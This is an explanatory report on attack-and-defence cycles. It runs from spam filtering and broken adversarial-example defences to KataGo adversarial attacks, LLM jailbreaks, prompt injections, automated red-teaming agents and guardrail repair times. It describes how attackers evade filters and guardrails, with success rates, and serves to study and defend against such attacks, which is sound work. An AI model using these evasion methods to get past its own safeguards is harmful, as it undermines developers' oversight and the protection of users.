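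In that test, however, the spammer kept using the old word list. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists, but they didn't test this. Retraining also carries a risk. Nelson reported that an attacker who controls just 1% of the training messages can make a filter unusable.

### From words to senders

Spammers can also get around a word filter by putting their text in an image. On 27 October 2010, a message advertising Viagra showed pills and prices in an image that linked to an online pharmacy. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study of the spam business by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced the message to Grum, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers controlled by criminals. A defender who can't read the text in an image can still check who sent the message and where the link goes.

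Spammers had moved to botnets partly because mail providers had shared lists of bad network addresses and closed down badly configured servers that would forward anyone's mail. Sending from thousands of hijacked computers spread the spam over thousands of addresses. This cost more than changing a word, but a market soon made it cheap. In 2011, Levchenko and colleagues noted, criminals could buy access to a thousand hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10, or in Western countries for about $200.

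Providers also began to judge senders by reputation, meaning their record of sending wanted or unwanted mail. From the mid-2000s they added sender authentication, which lets the receiving server check that a message really comes from the domain it names. This stops a spammer from using a bank's reputation by putting its address in the "From" line. A spammer can still buy a new domain and authenticate it, but that domain starts without a good reputation.

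Lowd and Meek noted in 2005 that a filter might catch padding by looking for lists of unrelated words, and that a spammer could respond by using a language model to turn the words into sentences. Current models can do this easily and can word every message differently. This makes wording a weaker signal and removes the repetition that once helped filters recognize bulk mailings. The models don't give spammers trusted accounts or well-regarded addresses, so signals that don't depend on the text become more useful.

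### Facebook's eighth hour

On a social network, spam can spread from victim to victim. Stein and colleagues, the Facebook engineers who described the adversarial cycle, plotted one phishing attack hour by hour. It began with a few accounts sending links to a fake page. Some recipients entered their passwords there, and the phishers used the stolen accounts to send more messages. Within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially.

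Facebook's system detected the attack in the eighth hour and responded immediately. It then improved the response and returned the stolen accounts to their owners, and the number of messages fell as the phishers ran out of accounts. Losing an account hurt the phishers more than having a message blocked, because they couldn't get the account back by rewording the message.

Such growth explains why the engineers prefer a rougher filter today to a more accurate one tomorrow. In Stein and colleagues' example, the attack spreads from 1,000 users to 100,000 in a day, doubling about every 3.6 hours. If the false alarms are a share of the affected users, the 2% filter raises 20 today and the 1% filter raises 1,000 tomorrow. Waiting also lets the attack reach more victims. If the attack stayed at 1,000 users, the filters would raise 20 and 10 false alarms, and waiting might be sensible. The argument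 for speed over accuracy therefore depends heavily on how fast the attack is growing.

Another of the engineers' reasons was that attacks change while someone refines a filter, which makes its training data less relevant. Facebook was also fighting many attacks at once, so time spent perfecting one filter delayed the response to other attacks.

To respond faster, the engineers had to change how they built filters. At first, adding a new signal meant writing code, reviewing and testing it, and sending it to thousands of machines. They replaced this process with a small programming language that let them write new rules and load them without restarting anything. In early 2011 the system checked 25 billion user actions a day, many of them in under 50 milliseconds.

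Even so, the engineers sometimes used slower signals, because attackers find it harder to adapt to those that draw on more data. Simple counts, such as how often users had posted a link in the past hour, were ready within 15 milliseconds. More complex information about links and network addresses took 5 to 10 seconds. The number of different people who had posted a link took up to a day, because the system had to combine records from the whole site.

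Facebook also found a way to act on messages it had already delivered. *Protecting the Graph*, a conference talk (Stein, 2011), gives the example of a link that Facebook recognises as bad only after delivery. Because clicks on links passed through Facebook's own servers, the company could still warn users before they reached the site, so late detection did less harm.

### Making each change expensive

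One of Stein's slides about phishing reads "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!", so Facebook looked for signals that were harder to change. Its earlier phishing filters relied on network addresses and the distance between successive login locations. These signals hindered attackers for a while, until they began logging in through botnets and other people's computers.

A defence can also fail because the attacker gets someone else to do the work it demands. Koobface, a malicious program active on Facebook and other sites from 2008 to 2011, ran on users' computers. When Facebook presented a puzzle to check that a human was present, Koobface showed it to the computer's owner with a threat to shut the machine down unless they solved it. Many people did, and the program's success rate was comparable to that of humans.

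Ten years later, *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) described a Facebook system that judges an account largely by the accounts around it. An attacker can easily control how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. The system computes more than 20,000 such features for each account. Connecting a fake account to lots of real people could make it look more normal, but many of them would reject the request, and other filters can detect those rejections.

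Facebook's system had been running for over two years and had led the company to act against hundreds of millions of accounts. Xu and colleagues estimated that it had reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27% beyond what other defences achieved, and they saw no signs of attackers adapting to it during their evaluation. This was the company's assessment of its own system, and many abusive accounts remained. Still, the result suggests that a defender can sometimes avoid a rapid cycle of attack and response by choosing a signal that attackers can't practically change.

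### Slowing the other side's learning

A defender can also reduce what attackers learn from each attempt. Facebook did this by hiding suspected phishers' messages from other users while still showing them to the senders. A platform can also delay its response. If it bans accounts in weekly batches, the owner of a banned account can't easily tell which of the week's actions was the mistake. Or it can limit attempts by capping the number of messages an account may send per hour. Attackers on Facebook got round such caps by creating many accounts in parallel, so a cap's effectiveness depends on how well the platform blocks fake accounts.

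Giving false answers is less attractive. Suppose a filter deliberately misclassifies a random 10% of messages. A spammer who sends each test three times and takes the majority result gets the wrong answer only 2.8% of the time. The spammer has to send three times as many tests, but the filter's ordinary users suffer the full 10% error rate. Lowd and Meek rejected random errors for this reason. They also considered adding errors only to borderline cases, but a spammer could infer from the inconsistent results that a message was near the threshold.

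The effect of delay can be stated more exactly. Suppose an attacker repeatedly chooses among K ways of wording a message. Each choice brings a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the filter blocks the message and 0 if it gets through. The attacker sees the loss for the chosen wording only, and only d rounds later. After T rounds, the attacker's *regret* is:

regret = expected total loss − total loss of the best single wording, chosen in hindsight

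Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, analysed a method that picks options at random, favours those with low estimated losses, and updates the estimates whenever a result arrives. They proved that its regret is at most of order

√((K + d) T ln K)

With 20 wordings and no delay, the bound is proportional to √20. With a delay of 200 rounds, it is proportional to √220, about 3.3 times as large. Average regret per attempt falls as the number of attempts grows, so the attacker needs 11 times as many attempts to guarantee the same average regret.

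In the bound, the delay is added to the number of options rather than multiplied by it, because the attacker can keep trying options while waiting for results. So the delay matters most when there are few options. With 1,000 wordings to choose from, the same delay would raise the bound by only about 10%, since finding a good one would take a long time anyway.

The formula also implies that an attacker gains little by making attempts faster if the platform always takes a day to respond. An attacker who makes 200 attempts a day waits 200 rounds for each result, and one who makes 2,000 a day waits 2,000 rounds. With 20 wordings, this tenfold increase lowers the bound on average regret over any given number of days by only about 4%. If feedback were immediate, it would lower the bound by 68%.

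This bound holds for every sequence of losses fixed in advance, including those that are hardest to learn from, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. An attacker might learn much faster against a filter that rarely changes. But the guarantee doesn't cover a defender who changes the filter in response to the attacker's choices, as a real defender would.

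Attackers can avoid the delay by testing somewhere else. A spammer who opens an account with the target's email provider can send messages to it and see at once whether they reach the inbox. A phisher can use a second account to check whether messages from the first arrive, which reveals whether the platform is showing them only to their sender. Stein and colleagues therefore tried to mislead such test accounts as well. An attacker may also test on a private copy of a filter, with no delay or limit on attempts. The copy is less useful if the real filter learns from private data and retrains often, because the two soon differ. Lowd and Meek's figures for guessing suggest that even a rough substitute helps, because public text alone brought the number of words down to 112.

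### The bank behind the spam

Filtering deals with only one part of the spam business. Levchenko and colleagues studied the rest from August to October 2010, using nearly a billion web addresses from spam. They visited the advertised shops and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, then asked which services behind the shops would be hardest to replace.

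| Service | How concentrated it was, weighted by spam volume | What a replacement took |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain registration | One company registered almost 40% of advertised domains | Under $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | One company hosted just over 10% of web servers | A new server on demand, from about $30 a month |
| Card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks, set-up fees and extensive checks |

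Cutting off the largest registrar or hosting company would have disrupted a lot of spam, but not for long. Banks were harder to replace because few were willing to handle such risky sales. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying from the shops for another four months, and many shops still used the same bank. Most of the others had moved to a bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

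They proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served these shops. A few undercover purchases would identify a shop's new bank faster than the shop could find another one. They called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community". Defenders would gain this advantage from the structure of the business, without building a faster filter, because spammers can change a word in minutes but need weeks to replace a bank.

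The 2011 study didn't test the proposal, but events soon provided some evidence. Savage (2013), one of its authors, collected notices that sellers of pirated software sent to the people who advertised for them. In November 2011 Microsoft began complaining about the accounts that received the payments. On 20 November one seller announced that its accounts had suddenly been frozen, and two days later another closed its advertising programme while it looked for a new bank. The following January a leading advertiser wrote that the trade was coming to an end. Better filtering didn't cause these closures, but Microsoft's complaints weren't the only pressure on the sellers. A Latvian bank that several of them used also got into serious trouble in late November 2011.

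### What kept email usable?

Email remained usable even though spammers were still sending tens of billions of messages a day in 2011. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to keeping it usable, so any ranking of the causes is a judgement.

The structure of the spam business probably mattered most. Ordinary spam has to reach many people to make money, so each successful trick ends up in many mailboxes and becomes training data for the filters. The seller also needs a bank, and defenders can keep targeting that weak point however often the messages change. Large mail providers run their filters on their own servers, so they can deploy a fix without waiting for millions of users to install it.

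Cost mattered almost as much. Spam is worth sending only while it brings in more than it costs, so defenders didn't have to make evasion impossible. Forcing spammers to go from changing their wording to using botnets and new domains cut their profits even when the spam still arrived. This approach has limits because a market can bring the cost of a countermove back down, as the low prices of hijacked computers and domains show.

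Shared data helped defenders learn more from each failure, since one user's report could improve the filter for everyone. Work by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues shows how much sharing can help. If 20 learners face the same problem with 20 options and each gets the others' results one round later, the bound on their average regret is about 2.6 times lower than if they learn alone. If the results take ten rounds to arrive, the bound is only about 1.3 times lower, so slow sharing loses much of the benefit. The same calculation applies to spammers who share what they learn.

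Defenders had to adapt quickly, but there is little evidence that speed decided the outcome. Without retraining, Lowd and Meek's filters would have stopped catching most of the spam they used to block. Retraining restored their original performance, but only against a spammer who did not adapt again. In Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, where both sides kept adapting, neither gained a lasting lead. Fast repair kept the filters useful, while costs and bottlenecks made evading them less profitable.

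Most of these advantages are weaker against an attacker who wants one particular person's password. That attacker sends few messages, which gives filters little to learn from, and doesn't need a bank to process card payments for pills. AI probably helps this attacker more than it helps bulk spammers, because writing a convincing personal message used to take time, while changing a few words in a bulk mailing was always quick.

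## Why did published defences for machine-learning models keep failing?

Spam filters stayed useful partly because their owners could retrain them after each new trick. Researchers who publish a defence for a machine-learning model rarely update it after releasing the paper and code, so other researchers have as long as they like to break it. Since 2017, they have broken most of the defences they examined closely.

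### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The early defences mostly protected image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "truck". In 2013 researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier get it wrong. A picture altered in this way is an *adversarial example*. If x is the original picture and y its correct label, the attacker looks for a change δ such that:

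classifier's answer for x + δ ≠ y, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The limit ε keeps the change so small that the picture looks the same to a person. In one common test, each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale of 256.

The best-known defence is *adversarial training*, which creates adversarial examples while the classifier is still learning and teaches it to label them correctly. It looks for the classifier settings θ that achieve:

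min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The loss measures how wrong an answer is. Inside the brackets, a simulated attacker picks the change to the input that it finds most damaging for the current classifier. Outside them, the defender adjusts the classifier's settings to reduce the damage. Adversarial training repeats these two steps many times before the classifier faces a real attacker. But training on one kind of small change gives limited protection against other kinds, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner noted in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

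### Breaking other people's defences

A *static defence* stays the same while attackers probe it. An *adaptive attack* is revised by the attacker according to how a particular defence responds. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tried adaptive attacks on ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues did the same for nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked 13 more, nearly all of which their developers had already tested with some form of adaptive attack.

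| Re-examination | Defences | What happened to them | What the attacker knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images | Three levels, from unaware of the defence to full knowledge (results are for full knowledge) |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | Six failed completely and one partly | Everything except the outcome of the defence's random choices |
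| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | All 13 fell well short of their authors' claims | Everything |

One of the ten detection methods worked well only against attackers who didn't adapt to it. On images of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of adversarial examples made by an attacker who didn't know it was there. When Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to defeat the detector as well, every attempt succeeded, with only about 10% more distortion than before.

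The attackers in these tests could usually read the defence's code and inspect its settings. Security researchers often assume attackers know this much, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out. Real attackers often know less, but Carlini and Wagner also broke the detection methods knowing only how their designers had trained them, so hiding the settings wouldn't have been enough.

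In the 2018 tests, the two defences that did not fail in this way both used adversarial training. The better one, by Madry and colleagues, still labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly, and the attacks didn't contradict its published claims. The six that failed completely labelled between 0% and 9% correctly when used on their own. Training against attacks gave partial protection, while most of the other defences had only stopped the standard attack methods from working.

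According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that their authors tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 defences they examined, using existing tools, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the failures. Many authors had reused an attack designed for a different defence without adjusting it to their own. The 13 weren't a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues picked them to illustrate different ideas, but they did so before knowing the results and reported every one.

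Critics also have the attacker's usual advantage of needing only one successful attack, as Athalye and colleagues pointed out. Authors probably also stop looking for flaws sooner, because a few failed attacks on their own defence give them a publishable result, while a critic whose attacks fail has nothing to publish yet.

The pattern continued when the field turned to language models. Defenders of these models worry about *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse, and *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences against these threats, with a success rate above 90% for most of them. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original papers.

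### Can AI agents do the testing?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. If that were still true, the number of people who can design such attacks would limit how quickly researchers could discover that a defence doesn't work.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break 75 defences for image classifiers, given each defence's description and code. Of these, 51 came from real research projects, and 24 were tidied-up versions from a self-study course. In the first version of the study, the best agent on the real defences broke 21% of them. By the final version, a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course versions. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, but they did about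 equally well on the course versions, so testing only on those would have hidden most of the difference.

Those models are now more than a year old. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly revised attack programs and checked the results. Their attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods and raised the success rate against one safety filter from 48% to 80%. The agents mostly recombined earlier ideas, and did much worse without a library of past methods and results. That reliance on past work fits the role of memory in Yin and colleagues' model of failure. *Claudini* proposes that such automated attacks should be the minimum test for any new defence.

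*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection on five models, using an automated attacker that adapts to each defence. It found that fixed sets of attacks often make a defence look better than it is. Many of the ten defences either were insecure or made the agent much less useful.

Some newer results favour the defender. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that fixed attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, and that adapting them by hand to each scenario raised this only to 2.1%. The gains were also limited on two larger models, and the paper concludes that attack methods currently lag behind defences. *APEX* (2026) presents a defence that blocked every adaptive attack on two benchmarks. Its developers also tried the *AutoDojo* attacker in another setting, where it hardly improved on the original attacks. They left that result out of their main results because it was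 too weak a test of the defence.

A low attack success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also shown rates near zero when their developers tested them. So the *APEX* result is promising, but it will mean more once people who want to break the defence have tried.

### The Go program that kept losing

All these defences might have failed because the models weren't good enough at their main task. The board game Go provides a way to check this, because Go programs are far better than any human. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games.

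The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting the program to build a ring of stones around a small group. KataGo didn't detect that the ring itself could be captured, and lost all of it at once. People see this danger easily once someone has explained it, and human experts have beaten KataGo with the same trick.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of fixing the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun, was to add positions with dangerous rings to the program's training games. The program stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the December 2023 version. One won 65% of games with a new kind of ring, and another exploited an unrelated mistake to win 91% when KataGo searched less per move. In February 2024 the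 developer added positions from both, and by May their win rates had fallen to 3% and 0%. But a further attacker, trained from an earlier one, won 75% of games against the May version. Its additional training took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), compared with about 41,500 for the May version.

Their second fix was to run this contest deliberately over nine rounds. In each round they first trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then they froze the defender and trained the attacker until it won again or used up its training budget.

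| Round | Retraining the defender (GPU-days) | Training the next attacker (GPU-days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

Attack therefore took about 18 times as much compute as repair. This ratio is rough. Tseng and colleagues thought a better training schedule could have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth round, and in rounds five, six and eight they stopped before the attacker had become very effective.

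Nine rounds of training made the defender harder to beat but did not make it safe. By the end it lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. The ninth new attacker, which it had not seen, won 59% of games, and 42% when the defender searched 16 times as much before each move. Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never met the earlier versions of the defender. These won 81% and 91% of games when the defender used a low search setting, which is still superhuman in normal play, but only 4% and 5% when it searched eight times as much. The first used less than 5% of the computing that went into the defender.

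The third fix replaced the program's type of neural network, in case the network's design was causing the failures. The new program beat professionals in two games out of three, but lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it.

Nearly all the successful attackers used some version of the ring. The versions look alike to a person, and someone who knows how to beat one can almost certainly beat them all. The program had to learn each version separately. Each round took few resources, but the program learned too little per attempt because what it learned from one attack hardly helped it against the next.

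The case also shows that playing strength and robustness are different things. The original KataGo won 66% of its games against the version with nine rounds of extra training. But the original lost almost every game to the ring attacker, while the retrained version beat that attacker almost every time. No ranking of the three by strength predicts who beats whom. Extra search helped, but the original KataGo still lost 72% of games when it used ten million search steps per move. These results don't settle whether larger models are generally harder to fool.

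### When the defender keeps learning too

The extension of Yin and colleagues' model suggested that frequent updates could protect a defender by making what the attacker had learned obsolete. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) offers relevant data from a contest between two language models.

In each of 24 rounds, the attacking model made 16 attempts at each of 96 harmful requests. A third model judged which attempts had worked, and training then made the attacker more likely to produce attempts like those. Tava ran the contest in three ways:

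| Version | Attacker updates | Defender updates | Attempts that succeeded in rounds 21–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides learn | 24 | 12 | 57–65% |
| Defender never changes | 24 | 0 | 51–67% |
| Both learn, but the attacker's training steps are half as large | 24 | 12 | 25–35% |

Tava found that updating the defender did not make the attacker's experience obsolete. Tava matched each attempt with the most similar attempt at the same request in the previous round. In the first half of the contest, attempts whose match had succeeded did better than the others by 13 to 14 percentage points in all three versions. When both sides learned at full speed, the advantage was 14.1 points just after a defender update and 12.7 points when the defender hadn't changed. That difference is well within the noise, and the data rule out the possibility that an update reduced the advantage by more than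 about 3 points.

By the later rounds, the defender preferred the right response on nearly all its recent training examples, yet more than half of the new attacks still worked. Like KataGo, it learned more about the attacks it had seen than about the weakness behind them. Its updates seemed to help for a while. In five of the six rounds from 7 to 12, the attacker's success rate was 3 to 11 percentage points lower than against the defender that never changed.

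But each defender update took only about 12 training steps, while the attacker took up to 128 between updates. The steps aren't directly comparable, but a defender that trained much more might have done better, so the experiment doesn't show that updating generally fails to make what an attacker has learned obsolete. Tava also ran each version only once, and two runs with identical settings had already diverged by the second round.

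The third version gives some evidence about learning per attempt. The attacker made as many attempts over as many rounds as in the first version, but changed less after each one, and ended with about half the success rate. This is only a single run, but researchers rarely hold the number of rounds fixed and vary how strongly one side responds to its results.

Learning also made the attacker repetitive. When it trained at full strength, its attempts at any one request had lost almost half their variety by the end, whether or not the defender changed. More than 80% of them began with the same four words. This repetition gives a defender an obvious pattern to block, but a defender that trains only on those attacks gets little practice against others.

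### Moving last and moving fast

A published defence that blocks most attacks still fails if an attacker can keep trying until one works. The attacker doesn't need to be quick if the defence never changes after publication. Speed starts to matter if the defender comes back to look for the remaining weaknesses.

Most tests of published defences resemble the first situation, in which the defender moves once and the attacker then makes as many attempts as needed. The formula for adversarial training has the same order, since the attacker chooses δ after the defender has chosen θ. Nasr and colleagues' success rates above 90% show the advantage of moving last with plenty of resources. They assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, and they state that they weren't trying to find out how hard any particular defence is to break. Like the re-examinations of 2017, 2018 and 2020, their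 results give good reason to distrust a defence that can't change, but they can't show that the attackers won by iterating faster, because the defenders weren't iterating at all.

The result of the nine rounds of Go depended heavily on which side moved last. Tseng and colleagues ended with an attack that the defender had no chance to answer, and the attacker won. Had they stopped just before that attack, after the ninth repair, the defender would have been beating every attacker in the series.

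The computing times for repairs and attacks allow a rough estimate of how often the attacker would be in control if the contest continued. If both sides have the same number of processors, the defender notices each new attack at once, and each repair stops the current attack completely, then the attacker is in control during the 282 GPU-days of repairs but not during the 5,114 GPU-days of searching for new attacks. That is about 5% of the time. An attacker with 18 times as many processors as the defender would be in control half the time.

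The results of the same experiment are therefore bleak about moving last but fairly hopeful about moving fast. The hopeful result needs caution because Tseng and colleagues gave the defender a copy of each attacker to practise against, whereas a real defender may see only a few lost games, and may see them late. A 5% success rate is also enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

Tava's experiment is closer to a test of speed because both sides kept changing. It doesn't support the idea that any regular update will disrupt an attacker, but its defender changed too little to show what a fast one could do. The work on automated attacks is also relevant to speed, because automation reduces the resources an attacker needs for each round. It could help defenders too. In the Go contest, finding new attacks to train against took nearly all the resources, and Tseng and colleagues suggested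 that more efficient ways of finding them would let a defender train against many more before release.

They also suggested defences that keep updating while an attacker searches for a weakness. Companies that run language models on their own servers can do this, much as large mail providers do with spam filters.

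## How quickly are jailbreaks found and blocked?

How much a company gains from being able to update a language model's defences depends on how long each repair takes.

### The repair cycle

For a model in public use, the contest is a cycle of five steps. Someone finds a jailbreak. The developer notices it through its own monitoring or a report. Engineers then build a fix. Retraining the model itself is expensive, so they often retrain a *guardrail* instead, a smaller model that screens messages going into and out of the main one. The developer checks the fix and releases it, and attackers start looking for a variant that gets through.

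The attacker is in control from the discovery of a jailbreak until the release of a fix, as in the Attack and Detect phases at Facebook. Researchers have published how many hours it takes to find a jailbreak and to build a fix, but they have mostly measured the search for the next variant in attempts. Outsiders know very little about how long developers take to notice a jailbreak or to release a fix.

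### A thousand lessons from one failure

The first full statement of fast repair as a strategy came from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release. Instead of trying to withstand every attack, they proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each whole family after seeing a few examples. Their most effective method has four steps:

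1. The developer finds one successful jailbreak from a new family.
2. A language model writes up to 1,000 imitations of it, spread over many harmful requests.
3. The guardrail trains on the imitations together with ordinary harmless messages.
4. The developer sets the guardrail's threshold so that it refuses about as many messages as before.

Peng and colleagues tried this on six families of jailbreak and three language models. After the guardrail had seen one example per family, the success rate of new attacks from the same families fell more than 240-fold. For altered versions, which represent an attacker's next variant, it fell more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but that result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the harmless messages used for training and testing came from the same collection.

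In this experiment, the defender gained more from training on many imitations of each failure than from using a more capable model to write them. When the guardrail trained on the single examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, counting both original and altered versions. With 1,000 imitations per family, 1.3% did. Writing the imitations with the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the success rate by about 40%.

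Peng and colleagues fixed the altered versions in advance, so nobody in the experiment tried to get round the repaired guardrail. They warned that attackers who know how a guardrail updates itself may be able to design attacks around it. They also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards by checking answers the model has already sent. The experiment treated a classifier's judgements as correct, so the developer always knew what needed repair.

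### Guardrails that learn in use

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail designed to detect new jailbreaks by itself. The guardrail flags messages that look unlike its training data and then trains on them. In a test with ten kinds of jailbreak, it flagged 95.5% of the attacks, and 96.8% of the messages it flagged were attacks. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new kind of jailbreak, compared with four for LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail that received the same training. The slowest case took 38 updates. Each update used a single message, so these figures measure learning per attempt, not how many hours a repair would take.

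Learning about new attacks barely affected how AdaptiveGuard handled ordinary messages. Yang and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and drops when a guardrail misses harmful messages or blocks harmless ones. The score stayed at about 85 throughout.

But harmful messages can look ordinary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past a commercial guardrail. Three were new disguises for familiar harmful requests, and three were harmful topics that the guardrail didn't cover. Two of those topics were kinds of misinformation written in plain language. AdaptiveGuard never flagged them, so it never learned to block them.

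The commercial guardrail belongs to Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company that employs some of the paper's authors. Since April 2026 Sangfor has repaired it mainly with a system of AI agents, but people still confirm each new threat. Ming and colleagues timed the stages of a repair:

| Stage | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Staff confirm the threat and describe it | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless | 5 hours |
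| An agent checks the examples and favours those the current guardrail gets wrong | 3 hours |
| The guardrail retrains | 6 hours |
| Extra training if the result falls short (two of the six repairs) | 8 hours |

A repair therefore takes 16 or 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's old manual process, which implies a speed-up of between 1.7 and 5.6 times. The 16 or 24 hours don't include the company's release review or the time it takes for at least 30 examples of a threat to appear, which staff need before they can begin a repair.

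From April to June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other one and handed it to the staff, who had previously managed three or four threats a month. The six threats studied in detail also show how far each repair helped against the next threat:

| Threat, in order of repair | F1 score of the original guardrail | Just before its own repair | Just after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
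| First disguise | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Second disguise | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Third disguise | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Five repairs for other threats raised the Sangfor guardrail's score on the last threat by 11 points, and the repair for that threat added another 28. KataGo also had trouble with new versions of the ring attack, even after repairs against earlier ones. But because each repair retrained Sangfor's guardrail on all the earlier examples, its scores on the repaired threats stayed above 95.

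The repairs reduced how often the guardrail blocked harmless messages. The original guardrail caught 43% of harmful gambling messages and blocked 18% of harmless ones on the same subject. After the repair, it caught 99% of the harmful messages and blocked 1.5% of the harmless ones. In the test with the second disguise, the share of harmless messages blocked fell from 67% to under 2%. Much of this improvement came from the harmless training examples, which trained the guardrail not to treat an odd style or a sensitive subject as harmful in itself.

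### Finding attacks before the attackers do

A developer can also improve a guardrail without waiting for a real attack. In *DARWIN*, a system described by Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), an automated attacker gathers known strategies, develops new ones and tries them on the current guardrail. The guardrail trains on the results, and the attacker then looks for ways past the new version.

The finished guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of harmful messages across nine benchmarks, compared with 89.0% for the best of six others. To test whether the repeated rounds mattered, Qi and colleagues trained another guardrail with the same budget and number of examples, but had the attacker produce all the examples in advance, in its final, strongest form. That guardrail caught 89.6%, so repeating the cycle halved the share of harmful messages that got through. This is unusually clean evidence that iteration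 helps, although the defender was practising against its own attacker.

Practice against varied attacks gave the guardrail some protection against unfamiliar ones. Attacks from families that Qi and colleagues had kept out of training succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the guardrail and 26% of the time against the last one. When the attacker's collection of strategies never grew, the final rate was 49%.

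A defence can always look stronger by refusing more messages, so a falling attack success rate means little without the rate of wrongful refusals. The guardrail let through nearly all ordinary harmless messages. On two sets of harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones, it wrongly refused 2.4% and 20%. The runner-up, YuFeng-XGuard, refused 6% and 41%. When Qi and colleagues left harmless messages out of the training, wrongful refusals on the harder set rose from 20% to 75%.

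OpenAI repeatedly tests and retrains the agent in its Atlas browser, because the web pages the agent reads may contain prompt injections. An attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, searches for injections that work. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent against them and strengthens the safeguards around it. The company doesn't expect to ever solve the problem completely.

### Rules instead of retraining

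Even a 16-hour repair is slow if the attacker needs only minutes. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) update the defence without retraining. They argue that attackers can learn from each failed attempt against a deployed defence, while typically "the defense learns nothing about the attacker". After the agent finishes each task, a judge model reads the full record. If the agent did something harmful, the system writes a short rule describing what to look for and how to respond. Before later tasks, the agent receives the few rules that seem most relevant.

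Le and colleagues tested this against two automated attackers that revise their attempts after each response. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which they succeeded:

| Model and attacker | No defence | Best of four other defences | Self-Evolving Defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98% | 80% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50% | 35% | 8% |
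| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30% | 23% | 7% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 16% | 10% | 9% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19% | 12% | 10% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28% | 14% | 11% |

The learning defence did better every time. Its lead was very large on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was easy to jailbreak without protection, but mostly small on the other two models. The DeepSeek results alone would make the case for continual learning look much stronger than it is.

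Early lessons also helped the defence more than later ones. In a separate run with X-Teaming and GLM-5.2, the attacker succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% when the defence learned from only the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when it kept learning. The first 100 requests therefore accounted for 10 of the 14 percentage points of the reduction.

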